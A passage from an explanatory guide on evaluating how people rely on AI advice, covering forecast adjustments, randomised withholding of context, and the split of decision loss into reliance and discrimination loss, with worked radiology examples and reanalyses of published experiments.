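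|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 56 | 20 |
| 400 | 25 | 81 | 20 |
| 100 | 400 | 83 | 80 |

These figures follow the pattern that Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove for their own models. The two questions work equally well for a perfectly consistent person. The advantage of the adjustment grows with people's error in using public information and shrinks with their error in using private information. Experiments with students and workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk supported these predictions.

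The second row also shows why a poor forecaster can be worth consulting. Her direct forecasts have an average squared error of 125, compared with 100 for the algorithm alone, but combining her forecasts with the algorithm's reduces the error to 56.

An evaluator can also use the adjustment to study reliance, by asking for it first and then letting the person make the final forecast. If a manager says the algorithm should add 15 units but then sets her final forecast only 6 units above the algorithm's, she has dropped more than half of her own correction. The weight on advice wouldn't show this, because it depends on her whole first forecast, including her errors about information the algorithm had.

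The method fails if people are wrong about what the algorithm used. A doctor who wrongly believes that a program used a blood test will not adjust for it. People may also adjust too much if the algorithm reflects their information indirectly. Suppose an ice-cream seller knows that this week is hot, and the algorithm has no weather data. The algorithm still has yesterday's sales, which were high because of the heat, so the seller should adjust by less than the full effect of the weather.

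Adjustments are also awkward for probabilities, because the same evidence changes different starting probabilities by different amounts. A sign that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 17% would raise a probability of 50% to 95%. It is better to ask the doctor how many times more common she thinks the sign is among patients with the disease than among those without it, and then calculate the new probability.

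Software can collect more detailed adjustments. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with Walmart sales data. One version of the software split each forecast into a trend, a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and events, and let users change each part. If a manager adds 20 units to "events", the evaluator learns how much she changed the forecast and something about why.

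### Withholding context or advice at random

If people can't say what their private information is worth, an evaluator can still measure its average value by giving it to them in some cases and not in others, as Agarwal and colleagues did with clinical histories. Suppose doctors in a study of this kind make the following numbers of correct diagnoses per 100 patients:

| | Without the AI's advice | With the AI's advice |
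|---|---|---|
| Without clinical history | 65 | 70 |
| With clinical history | 73 | 75 |

The history adds 8 correct diagnoses when doctors work alone and 5 when they also see the advice. The gain may be smaller because the advice already reflects part of what the history would have told them, or because doctors give the history less attention once they have the advice. To tell which, the evaluator needs to know the most a doctor could gain from the history. If adding the history to the advice raises the benchmark from 70 to 83, the doctors are missing 8 of the 13 correct diagnoses they could have gained.

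Nobody should withhold a history from a doctor who is treating a real patient, so these studies normally use past cases. The evaluator also has to show each doctor a case only once or leave a long gap between viewings, so that doctors don't remember the history when they judge the case without it. The design can't measure the value of information that was never recorded in the file, such as how the patient looked.

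Withholding the advice at random gives the evaluator some unaided decisions without asking for a first answer in every case, but it may also change how people respond to the remaining advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied people making a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The researchers chose at random when to withhold it, so the quality of the advice was the same in both groups. Withholding some of it made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the rest, and tended to make other people less likely to. The researchers had also told participants that the AI would advise selectively, which may have contributed to the effect. An evaluator who withholds advice should include a comparison group that always receives it.

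People who considered themselves expert also accepted less advice as the session went on, although the advice was always appropriate. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's recommendations with their own judgement. If every participant sees the cases in the same order, an evaluator could mistake this decline for an effect of the later cases themselves. Randomizing the order for each participant avoids this.

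### Can a planted number stand in for an expert's knowledge?

A private feature in an experiment is a number with a fixed effect on the outcome. An expert's private information is often tacit, meaning she can use it without being able to describe it. A doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without knowing whether his colour, his breathing or his silence gave her that impression. She can't say how much weight the impression should get, and it may come partly from the X-ray, which the program has also read.

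It is hard to know whether this makes real private information harder to use. The doctor's impression is vaguer than a number on a screen, but she has had years of practice with patients, while a participant in an online experiment may have first seen the private feature ten minutes earlier. The 20% to 61% increase in error is therefore a poor guide to how much averaging would increase doctors' error. The argument against a constant weight still applies to doctors, because it requires only that private information be more useful in some cases than in others. An evaluator would have to test whether doctors use a constant weight.

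Feature transparency should help experts too. A doctor who learns that the program reads only the X-ray knows that her impression of the patient is private, even if she can't explain the impression. She may still struggle to tell how much of her suspicion came from the patient rather than the scan.

That difficulty also affects the choice between a direct forecast and an adjustment. If experts can't separate their private information from the rest of their judgement, their adjustments will contain a lot of random error, as in the last row of the table of P and Q, where asking for the adjustment had almost no advantage. An evaluator who is unsure can run a small pilot, asking a random half of the group for a forecast and the other half for an adjustment, and see which answers improve the AI's predictions more.

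Some experiments use real evidence and still control who sees it, such as clinical histories or the photographs that Hemmer and colleagues gave to people predicting house prices. People see the evidence in its natural form, and the experimenter knows that the AI didn't have it. But no equation gives the effect it should have, so the evaluator has to estimate that from outcomes.

This can take more cases than one might expect. In the example of 100 patients, 16 of the 40 without the sign had the disease. If the evaluator had only those 40 patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 55%, so she couldn't be sure that overriding the AI was right. With the same proportion among 100 patients without the sign, she could barely rule out a rate of 50%. An experimenter who plants the signal knows the rate from the start and can judge a participant's decision after a single case.

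## Step four: compute the benchmark and split the loss

Evaluators can use the advice, first answer, final decision and outcome for each case to calculate how much payoff the person lost by using the AI imperfectly. They can then split this loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues developed the method to replace counts of correct and incorrect advice, which can make someone look over-reliant even when they would do better by always following the AI.

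### The calculation

The calculation starts with the reliance level, L. A disagreement is a case where the AI's advice differs from the first answer.

L = (disagreements where the person adopts the AI's advice) / (all disagreements)

Next comes the rational baseline, R₀, which is the better of two fixed policies:

R₀ = the larger of (average payoff from always following the AI) and (average payoff from always keeping the first answer)

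The rational benchmark, R, belongs to an ideal decision-maker who picks one of the two answers in each case, after considering all the signals the benchmark includes:

R = average over all cases of the larger of (expected payoff of the AI's advice) and (expected payoff of the first answer)

The difference R − R₀ is the most anyone can gain by choosing case by case instead of sticking to one policy. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for both losses.

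The fourth quantity, R_L, is the best expected payoff possible at the person's own reliance level. To find it, the evaluator calculates the AI's advantage in each disagreement, which is the expected payoff of its advice minus that of the first answer. The evaluator then sorts the disagreements from the largest advantage to the smallest and has the ideal decision-maker follow the AI from the top of the list until the share followed reaches L. If B is the average payoff of the person's actual decisions, then

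reliance loss = (R − R_L) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (R_L − B) / (R − R₀)

The two losses add up to (R − B) / (R − R₀). A total below 1 means the person did better than both fixed policies, so she achieved complementary performance.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 patients has a lung infection. Fifty of the patients have scars from an old illness. The radiologist knows this from their histories, but the AI does not have this information. The AI is right for 80% of the patients without scars and 40% of those with scars. Whenever the AI is wrong, her first answer is right. Both kinds of error are equally bad.

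Always following the AI gives 40 + 20 = 60 correct diagnoses, and always keeping the first answer gives 10 + 30 = 40, so the baseline is 60. The best policy is to follow the AI for patients without scars and keep the first answer for those with scars. That gives 40 + 30 = 70, which is the benchmark.

The radiologist follows the AI for 35 patients of each kind and gets 54 right. The best decision-maker with the same reliance level of 70% would follow the AI for all 50 patients without scars and only 20 with them, and would get 66 right. The gap between benchmark and baseline is 10, so

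reliance loss = (70 − 66) / 10 = 0.4

discrimination loss = (66 − 54) / 10 = 1.2

Here she is with four colleagues who see the same patients:

| Follows the AI, no scars | Follows the AI, scars | Reliance level | Correct | Best at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50% | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 35 | 70% | 54 | 66 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 50 | 70 | 0 | 2.0 |
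| 50 | 50 | 100% | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 60% | 60 | 68 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The colleague who follows the AI for 25 patients of each kind has exactly the right overall reliance rate but the worst score. Each time he rejects the AI's advice for a patient without scars, he loses 0.6 of a correct diagnosis on average, and each time he accepts it for a patient with scars, he loses 0.2. He therefore loses 15 correct diagnoses through under-reliance and 5 through over-reliance, and his overall rate reveals neither problem.

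The radiologist in the second row over-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition because her reliance level is 70% and the best level is 50%. But she loses more diagnoses by rejecting advice she should have taken (9) than by accepting advice she should have rejected (7).

### What reliance loss doesn't measure

A reliance loss of 0.4 amounts to 4 correct diagnoses, but the radiologist would gain them by following the AI less often only if she already knew which patients to follow it for. She can't yet tell which patients those are, so if someone persuades her to lower her rate from 70% to 50%, she will do only as well as the colleague in the third row, and her score will fall from 54 to 50.

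The split depends on which problem we imagine fixing first. Guo and colleagues fix the choice of cases first, which gains 12 diagnoses, and then the rate, which gains another 4. Fixing the rate first loses 4, and then fixing the choice of cases gains 20. Either order raises the total from 54 to 70. Someone who can't tell the cases apart gets 40 + 20 × L of them right in this example, so she should follow the AI every time. Before recommending a change in how often people follow the AI, an evaluator should therefore also work out what that change would do given their current ability to tell the cases apart.

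If the scoring rule doesn't count effort, reliance loss can include the sensible effort-saving that Holstein and colleagues describe, so it isn't necessarily a mistake either.

### Two traps in the calculation

Pooling people can hide reliance loss. Suppose one radiologist always follows the AI and another never does. Their combined reliance level is 50%, the best level, so calculating for the pair gives no reliance loss. Calculated separately, their reliance losses are 1 and 3. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by finding R_L at each participant's own reliance level and then averaging.

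The other possible mistake is to leave in cases where the first answer and the advice agree. Both options have the same payoff in these cases, so they cancel out of both losses as long as the person sticks with the agreed answer. The evaluator still has to remove them before sorting. Guo and colleagues' published pseudocode counts how often a participant adopted the AI's advice in disagreements, but then sorts all of the participant's cases, including the agreements.

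Suppose the radiologist and the AI also agree on 100 cases. The sorted list starts with the 50 disagreements about patients without scars, continues with the 100 agreements, where the AI's advantage is zero, and ends with the patients with scars. She adopted the AI's advice 70 times, and the first 70 cases on this list include no patients with scars, so her reliance loss is 0 instead of 0.4. Guo and colleagues may have removed agreements before their own analysis, but anyone who follows the pseudocode as written will understate the loss from over-reliance.

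### When no two cases are alike

Finding L, R₀ and B requires only adding up payoffs. R and R_L are harder to find because they depend on how often the AI is right among cases with the same signals. In many studies no two cases have the same signals, for example because each hotel review is worded differently or each patient has a different combination of age, temperature and history.

Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, the evaluator treats the frequencies in the observed data as the true probabilities. If only one patient in the data is 61 years old with a temperature of 38.2°C, and the AI happened to be right about him, the ideal decision-maker assumes that the AI is always right about such patients. Mistaking chance features of the data for real patterns in this way is called overfitting.

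If every patient's record in the 100 disagreements is unique, the ideal decision-maker picks the right answer every time and scores 100 instead of 70. The gap between benchmark and baseline becomes 40, and the radiologist's losses become 0.25 and 0.9 instead of 0.4 and 1.2. The best reliance level also rises from 50% to 60%, because the AI was right in 60 of the disagreements, so the colleague who follows the AI half the time now appears to under-rely on it.

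An evaluator who uses the upper bound is in effect judging people by hindsight again.

For the lower bound, the evaluator groups similar cases and requires the ideal decision-maker to use one policy for each group. Guo and colleagues use k-means, a standard procedure that represents each case as a list of numbers and sorts the cases into k groups, with each case in the group whose average is closest. Grouping can only discard information, so the best payoff with groups can't exceed the true benchmark.

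A benchmark computed from groups of cases can be well below the score achievable with the private information if the groups mix cases that call for different decisions. Suppose the evaluator groups the patients by age, and 40 of the 50 older patients have scars, compared with 10 of the 50 younger ones. The AI is right about 36 of the younger patients and 24 of the older ones. The best policy based on age alone is to follow the AI for the younger group and override it for the older group, which gives 36 + 26 = 62 correct diagnoses. Someone who knew which patients had scars could reach 70.

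More groups make such mixing less likely, but very small groups bring overfitting back. Cross-validation is a way of choosing the number of groups. The evaluator splits the data at random, uses one part to form the groups and choose a policy for each, and then scores those policies on the other part. The table gives average scores per 100 disagreements when no group mixes patients with and without scars, except in the first row, where everyone is in one group:

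| Groups | Score on the data used to choose the policies | Score on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 groups of 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 groups of 5 | 76 | 65 |
| 100 groups of 1 | 100 | 60 |

With 20 groups, the AI will sometimes have been right by luck about, say, three of five patients with scars, and the policy for that group will then be wrong for new patients. The gap between the two scores shows this problem. Guo and colleagues choose the number of groups by balancing a higher expected payoff against a wider gap.

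The data has to be split by question, so that all answers to the same question land in the same part. If 100 people answer the same 20 test questions, a random split of their 2,000 answers puts every question in both parts. The ideal decision-maker can then do well on the "new" cases by remembering which questions the AI got right.

### How certain the losses are

Guo and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. The evaluator draws a random sample from the data, usually of the same size and with repeats allowed, recalculates every quantity, and does this many times. The spread of the results shows how much they could vary by chance.

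With only 100 disagreements, the radiologist's score of 54 could plausibly be anything from 44 to 64, a range twice as wide as the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. When each person contributes many answers, it is safer to draw whole people than single answers, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

The bootstrap can't correct an overfitted benchmark. If every patient's record is unique, the benchmark for the 100 disagreements is 100 in every bootstrap sample, so the estimate shows no uncertainty even though it is 30 points too high.

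### Hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues tested the method on three published experiments. The earliest comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), which asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The model was 87% accurate, while people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Showing people the model's prediction raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Adding shading to the words that most influenced the prediction raised it to 72.5%, and telling people the model's accuracy instead of shading words raised it to 74.6%.

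Lai and Tan concluded that performance trades off against human agency, since people did better as the model influenced them more. They thought explanations could reduce this trade-off, because the shaded words helped about as much as the accuracy figure without pushing people as openly to follow the model. They measured trust as the share of the model's predictions that people followed.

In the reanalysis, always following the AI scored higher than every group of participants, and the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than that, so people could add little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

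The losses are also hard to interpret when the gap between benchmark and baseline is small, because the evaluator divides by that gap. If the benchmark were 89%, people who were right 74.6% of the time would have a total loss of 7.2. If it were 88%, their total loss would be 13.4. An evaluator should therefore also report the losses in ordinary payoff units.

People who saw the accuracy figure and people who saw shaded words had similar reliance losses, but those who saw the figure had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure helped people understand something about how the model's predictions relate to the truth, even though it was the same beside every review and so couldn't single out the ones where the model was wrong. Someone who knows that a model is usually right may override it only when she has strong evidence of her own, and these overrides are more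 likely to be correct. Lai and Tan's own results fit this explanation, since people who saw the accuracy figure followed correct predictions significantly more often than incorrect ones, while people who saw the shaded words did not.

### Law school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help and found that the AI alone would have beaten the assisted people in nearly all of them. To give people more room to contribute, their own experiment used an AI about as accurate as its users. On 20 questions from the law school admission test, the model was right 65% of the time and people in a pilot study 67%.

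People with the AI's help did better than either the AI alone or unassisted people, whether or not they saw explanations. Explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing only the AI's confidence, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance was the reason.

Guo and colleagues found that these participants lost little through over-reliance and much more by choosing the wrong questions. The pattern held in every group, including the one that saw no explanations. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss, perhaps partly because of how Bansal and colleagues produced them. They condensed a test-preparation book's explanations for the correct answers and wrote supporting arguments of similar tone and length for the wrong ones. A reader who couldn't solve the question had little chance of telling which kind of argument she was reading.

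Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise when the AI is likely to be right. Common explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP instead describe which features led the AI to its answer.

The importance of the discrimination loss is more certain than its size. Guo and colleagues' main analysis uses the upper bound, which, with only 20 questions, effectively gives the ideal decision-maker the correct answers. Some of the measured loss therefore comes only from the difficulty of the questions. With grouped signals, discrimination was still the main source of loss, and reliance loss remained modest.

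### Predicting re-arrest

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the algorithm's prediction together with the question, and others gave a first answer before seeing it. According to Guo and colleagues, the original researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in accuracy or error rates.

Guo and colleagues found a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss among people who answered first. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the best overall rate without helping them choose the right cases. The two changes partly offset each other, so someone comparing only accuracy could easily miss them.

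This finding is the least certain of the three. Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with grouped signals in the appendix and write that all of their conclusions hold, but there they attribute the lower reliance loss in this experiment to the other group, possibly by mistake.

People who saw the prediction immediately gave no first answer, so their reliance level has to be estimated from other people's answers. Suppose a participant would have predicted re-arrest without help and the algorithm predicts it too, but the person whose answer is used in place of her first answer does not. Her final prediction of re-arrest then counts as adopting the algorithm's advice, although the advice didn't change her mind. This raises the measured reliance level in her group but not in the group that answered before seeing the prediction. The hotel-review and law-school experiments also used separate groups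 of unassisted people, so their reliance levels have the same weakness.

Guo and colleagues also report that people did better when stating a probability of re-arrest than when answering yes or no. They scored both kinds of answer as 1 minus the squared error. Under that rule, saying 50% for every defendant scores 0.75, while tossing a coin to answer yes or no scores 0.5 on average. So the higher scores for probabilities don't by themselves show that people were better at the task.

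### Choosing between two answers

The ideal decision-maker always adopts one of two existing answers. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proves that nobody can achieve complementarity this way, however well they choose. But the proof considers one case at a time, so it doesn't rule out beating both the AI and the person on average, as the benchmark of 70 does in the radiology example.

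A more serious problem arises when the best decision is neither answer. Suppose the radiologist also sees 20 patients for whom her first answer and the AI's advice are both "not infected", but the two sets of evidence combined make infection 80% likely. An ideal decision-maker who must adopt one of the two answers gets 4 of these patients right. The radiologist combines the evidence, treats all 20 and gets 16 right. Adding these patients to the 100 disagreements gives:

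| | 100 disagreements | 20 agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Benchmark | 70 | 4 | 74 |
| Best at her reliance level | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Radiologist | 54 | 16 | 70 |

Her discrimination loss is now (70 − 70) / 10 = 0, because the 12 diagnoses she gained by combining evidence cancel out the 12 she lost by following the AI for the wrong patients. An evaluator should calculate the two losses using only the disagreements, and compare decisions in the remaining cases with a benchmark that allows any action.

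Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit quantities such as sales forecasts, because people often settle on a number between their own and the AI's. A manager who always averages the two has a reliance level of zero, although the AI influences all of her orders. An evaluator can use the weight on advice and the squared error instead.

### What the first answer leaves out

Guo and colleagues' benchmark includes private information only through the first answer, so the losses can vary greatly with how much of that information the answer reveals.

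Recall the lung-infection doctor who first said that 40 of her 100 patients were not infected, then followed the AI for 15 of them and got 83 diagnoses right in all. Her yes-or-no first answers were right 78 times, which is the baseline. Her losses depend on what the evaluator recorded:

| Recorded private information | Benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no first answer | 78 | Undefined | Undefined |
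| Stated probability | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Full private signal | 86 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

If the signal is only a yes or a no, the benchmark equals the baseline, so the evaluator would have to divide by zero. Only the full signal shows her mistake with the five patients who had taken paracetamol.

More than half of the loss from misreading the evidence about those five patients counts as reliance loss. This is because she followed the AI for only 15 of the 40 patients, while the ideal decision-maker would follow it for 20. Reliance loss can therefore come from misreading evidence as well as from a general reluctance to follow the AI.

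### Other ways to separate rate from choice

Signal detection theory offers a similar split. It measures how well people can tell a signal from noise separately from how readily they report one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice, with one number for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and another, the response bias, for the general tendency to accept advice. A neutral bias works best when people and the AI are about equally accurate. When the AI is more accurate, people do better by accepting more of its advice. The paper also compares taking advice with combining independent human and AI answers. People who accepted a great deal of advice or very little had to be better at telling correct advice from incorrect to do as well.

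The usual measure of discrimination ability is

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of incorrect advice accepted)

where z converts a share into units of the standard normal curve. The radiologist who follows the AI for 35 patients of each kind accepts 70% of both correct and incorrect advice, so her d′ is 0. The ideal decision-maker accepts 67% of the correct advice and 25% of the incorrect, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

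An evaluator can calculate d′ from the advice, the decision and the outcome, without a benchmark. But d′ is based on outcomes, so it doesn't show how much discrimination was possible. A d′ of 1.1 is the best possible result for someone who knows only about the scars, but it could be poor for someone with better evidence.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the same theory to show that accuracy can miss differences in how much evidence people use. People who used "recommendation-driven" and "hypothesis-driven" systems had similar overall accuracy, but the recommendations led people, including experts in the field, to decide on less evidence.

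Another alternative avoids forcing a choice between two answers. In their later work on deepfake videos, Guo and colleagues calculate the best payoff someone could achieve by seeing only a person's decisions. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%.

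If everyone's estimates had been too high by the same amount, someone reading them could have corrected for that, and the 30% would have been higher. So people must have lost information that the AI had shown them. This measure is therefore closer to discrimination loss than to reliance loss, and it also works for probabilities and for answers that neither the person nor the AI suggested at first.

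### Remedies change both losses

A large reliance loss suggests changing how much people trust the AI in general, and a large discrimination loss suggests helping them tell cases apart. Guo and colleagues admit that in practice a remedy for one will probably affect the other.

Suppose the hospital puts a label on the screen for every patient with scars. The radiologist now follows the AI for 45 patients without scars and 15 with them. Her score rises from 54 to 64 and her discrimination loss falls from 1.2 to 0.4. Her reliance loss also falls, from 0.4 to 0.2, although nobody told her to follow the AI less. A general warning about the AI might have eliminated her reliance loss but lowered her score to 50. Evaluators should therefore judge a remedy by whether it improves decisions, preferably in a randomised comparison, and use the two losses to understand why.

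Another option is to change the AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses signal detection theory to show that people can do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones more clearly. If an AI is right in 65% of disagreements of every kind, nobody can get more than 65% of them right by choosing between its advice and their first answers. The AI in the example is right in only 60%, but suppose it gives a confidence of 80% for patients without scars and 40% for those with them. Even a radiologist who hasn't read the histories can then get 70% right by following its advice for patients without scars and keeping their first answers for the rest.

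Before adding an explanation, an evaluator can also check whether it could improve decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose three figures in *Explanations are a Means to an End*: the best performance possible with the explanation, how much of its value people's existing decisions don't already capture, and how much people's performance changes when they are given it. If an explanation identified the patients with scars, it could add up to 10 correct diagnoses to the baseline of 60. If it added only 2 in a trial, the hospital would have reason to train people to use it. Training would not help if the explanation could add none even in theory.

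Even a large discrimination loss doesn't show which kind of help people need. As Guo and colleagues point out, someone may follow the AI in the wrong cases because she misjudges how likely the AI is to be right or how likely she is to be right herself. The radiologist who follows the AI for too many patients with scars may not know that scars mislead it, or she may know this but underrate her own reading of their X-rays, and her decisions would look the same either way.

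## Step five: find out why people weigh the advice wrongly

A radiologist may follow the AI for the wrong patients because she misjudges the AI, misjudges herself, or counts the same evidence twice. Comparing the probabilities she states before and after the advice can help the evaluator identify the cause, if the evaluator can work out how much the advice should have changed her estimate.

### Measuring the weights

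Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds of disease, so on a logarithmic scale they add up. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.1 at 75% and −1.1 at 25%. With enough cases, an evaluator can use regression to find the weights b and d that best fit

log-odds after the advice = d × own log-odds + b × AI's evidence

The person's own log-odds come from her first answer, and

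AI's evidence = AI's log-odds − log-odds of the base rate

The base rate is the share of all patients who have the disease. Her first answer already reflects it, so leaving it in the AI's number would count it twice. If 10% of patients have the disease and the AI's estimate is also 10%, the estimate adds no information beyond the base rate.

Agarwal and colleagues take this form from the economist David Grether, who introduced it in 1980. If the AI's evidence is independent of the person's, b and d should both be 1. Suppose that half of all patients have the disease, a doctor's first answer is 30% and the AI says 80%. The correct combination is 63%. A doctor with d = 1 and b = 0.25 reaches only 38%, so she wrongly stays below a decision threshold of 50%.

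Agarwal and colleagues use "automation neglect" for cases where b is smaller than d, and "automation bias" for cases where b is larger. The absolute size of the weights also matters. A doctor whose weights are both 0.5 balances the two sources correctly, but all her probabilities are too close to 50%. This does no harm if her threshold for treatment is a 50% risk. If the threshold is 20%, she would treat a patient whose risk is 10%, because she would estimate it at 25%.

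People who average sales forecasts make a mistake by using the same weight for every product. In this task, a constant weight is fine because weak evidence already has log-odds close to zero, so it barely changes the total.

### Counting a scan twice

Suppose a doctor has read a scan that favours disease by 3 to 1, and has also noticed a private sign that counts 4 to 1 against it. From even prior odds, the two together give odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% probability of disease, so at a treatment threshold of 50% she leans against treatment.

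A program then reads the same scan, exactly as well as she did, and reports 75%. It has no evidence that she lacks, so she should stay at 43%. If she takes its reading as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by 3 again:

3/4 × 3 = 9/4, or 69%

She now treats the patient. She has judged the program correctly, because its evidence is worth 3 to 1, but she had already used that evidence and has now counted it twice. She appears to trust the program too much, since she had a good private reason to disagree and moved about 80% of the way to its number, so her manager might well tell her to be more sceptical.

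Scepticism would fix this decision and spoil others. Compare the program with another that also reports 75%, but does so after reading a blood test she hasn't seen:

| What the program has read | Correct probability | Doctor who counts the reading in full | Doctor who gives it a fifth of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan she has already read | 43% | 69% | 48% |
| A blood test she hasn't seen | 69% | 69% | 48% |

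The sceptical doctor makes the right decision about the first patient and the wrong one about the second. Telling her what information each program was given could help her with both.

### What the regression assumes

The regression described so far would miss the double counting. The doctor who moves from 43% to 69% has weights of b = 1 and d = 1, which look perfect. A doctor who correctly stays at 43% has b = 0, so the evaluator would conclude that she ignores the AI.

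Both conclusions are wrong because the formula treats the two readings as independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it. To allow for overlap, the evaluator has to replace the AI's evidence with the part that is new to this person:

AI's new evidence = log-odds given both sources − log-odds given the person's own evidence

In the scan example this is zero. In real data the evaluator has to estimate it from outcomes, by checking how many patients had the disease when the doctor's first estimate was about 43% and the AI's was about 75%.

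The evaluator can then run the regression both ways. If the version that assumes independence predicts people's final answers better, they are treating all the AI's evidence as new, a mistake called correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues use the broader term "signal dependence neglect", because the two sources can be related in ways that a single correlation doesn't describe.

### The radiologists

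Agarwal and colleagues ran this comparison on their chest X-ray experiment, in which 227 radiologists read cases with or without the clinical history and with or without the AI's predictions. The 324 cases came from Stanford's hospital system. Radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each abnormality.

The regression requires answers from the same radiologist about the same patient, with and without the AI. Thirty-three radiologists in Vietnam therefore assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before assessing the same patient again. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Together, the two groups gave 11,420 pairs of answers about two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one around the heart.

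Across the whole experiment, the clinical history brought radiologists' answers 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the AI's predictions brought their answers 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when it was uncertain. People who combined the evidence correctly would not get worse, on average, at any level of AI confidence.

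Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the regression. In the last column, a lower number means a better fit:

| How radiologists are assumed to treat the AI's evidence | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own evidence (d) | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allowing for overlap, one abnormality at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allowing for overlap, all abnormalities together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

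The first version fits far better than the others. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored its overlap with their own reading. With a weight of 0.26, evidence of 4 to 1 from the AI moved them only as far as evidence of 1.4 to 1 should have. The weight on the AI doubles between the first row of the table and the last, so an evaluator should always report the assumption behind a weight.

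Underweighting alone would not explain why the AI made some answers worse, because someone who moves too little still moves in the right direction. Ignoring overlap can lead someone to move in the wrong direction.

Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist gives one patient a 60% chance of having it after studying the X-ray. The AI's estimate is 40%. That is twice the base rate, so if she treats it as independent evidence, she raises her estimate to 80%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same X-ray, and it is usually higher than 40% for patients she puts at 60%. Suppose that, among those patients, an AI estimate of 40% is half as common in those with the abnormality as in those without it. She should then lower her estimate to 43%.

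Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the two ways of reading the AI would move the answer in opposite directions in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's output moved radiologists' answers 0.042 further from the specialists' verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas using it correctly would have moved them 0.085 closer.

The radiologists knew that the AI had read only the X-ray, and they had seen its output for fifty example patients. Just 16% thought it was inaccurate. Knowing what an AI has read is therefore not always enough for people to weigh its advice correctly. It did help the people who forecast product demand, but their private information was a separate number, whereas a radiologist's suspicion comes partly from the same X-ray that the AI read.

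The regression describes how people responded to the advice but doesn't establish their reasoning. As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, radiologists who combined evidence perfectly but had a mistaken idea of the AI could give the same answers as radiologists who combined it badly. The estimates also depend on a correction and an assumption, and anyone repeating the method will need both. Radiologists' inconsistency from one reading to the next distorts the weights, so Agarwal and colleagues correct for it using other radiologists' readings of the same case. They also must assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities, taken together, capture everything her reading shares with the AI's.

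People underweight human advice too, so a low weight on the AI doesn't necessarily mean they dislike AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds this underweighting in its own experiment. It also replots earlier data in which researchers labelled equivalent advice as coming from a human or an AI, and people revised their answers in much the same way under both labels. An evaluator who suspects that people distrust AI specifically can test this by changing the label.

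These mistakes made the radiologists much less accurate than they could have been. A statistical combination of their answers and the AI's was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. For lung opacities, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that even if a missed diagnosis is very harmful, the best policy involves radiologists in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they should decide without seeing the AI's answer. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have them decide with the AI's answer in many more cases.

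### How much overlap is too much

Amin and colleagues use a theoretical model to ask when advice does more harm than good. They begin with an identity:

benefit of assistance = value of the AI's new information − penalty for using it wrongly

The first term is the improvement that a perfect decision-maker would get from adding the AI to the person's evidence. With squared error as the measure, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's answer and the best possible one. In the scan example, the program adds no new information, so the first term is zero. The doctor says 69% instead of 43%, so the penalty is about 0.07, and the program increases her average squared error by that amount.

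Amin and colleagues study how the two terms change with overlap by imagining a person and an AI who ­each estimate a quantity from many small, independent clues. Each has some of the clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how good each source is but treats the two sources as independent.

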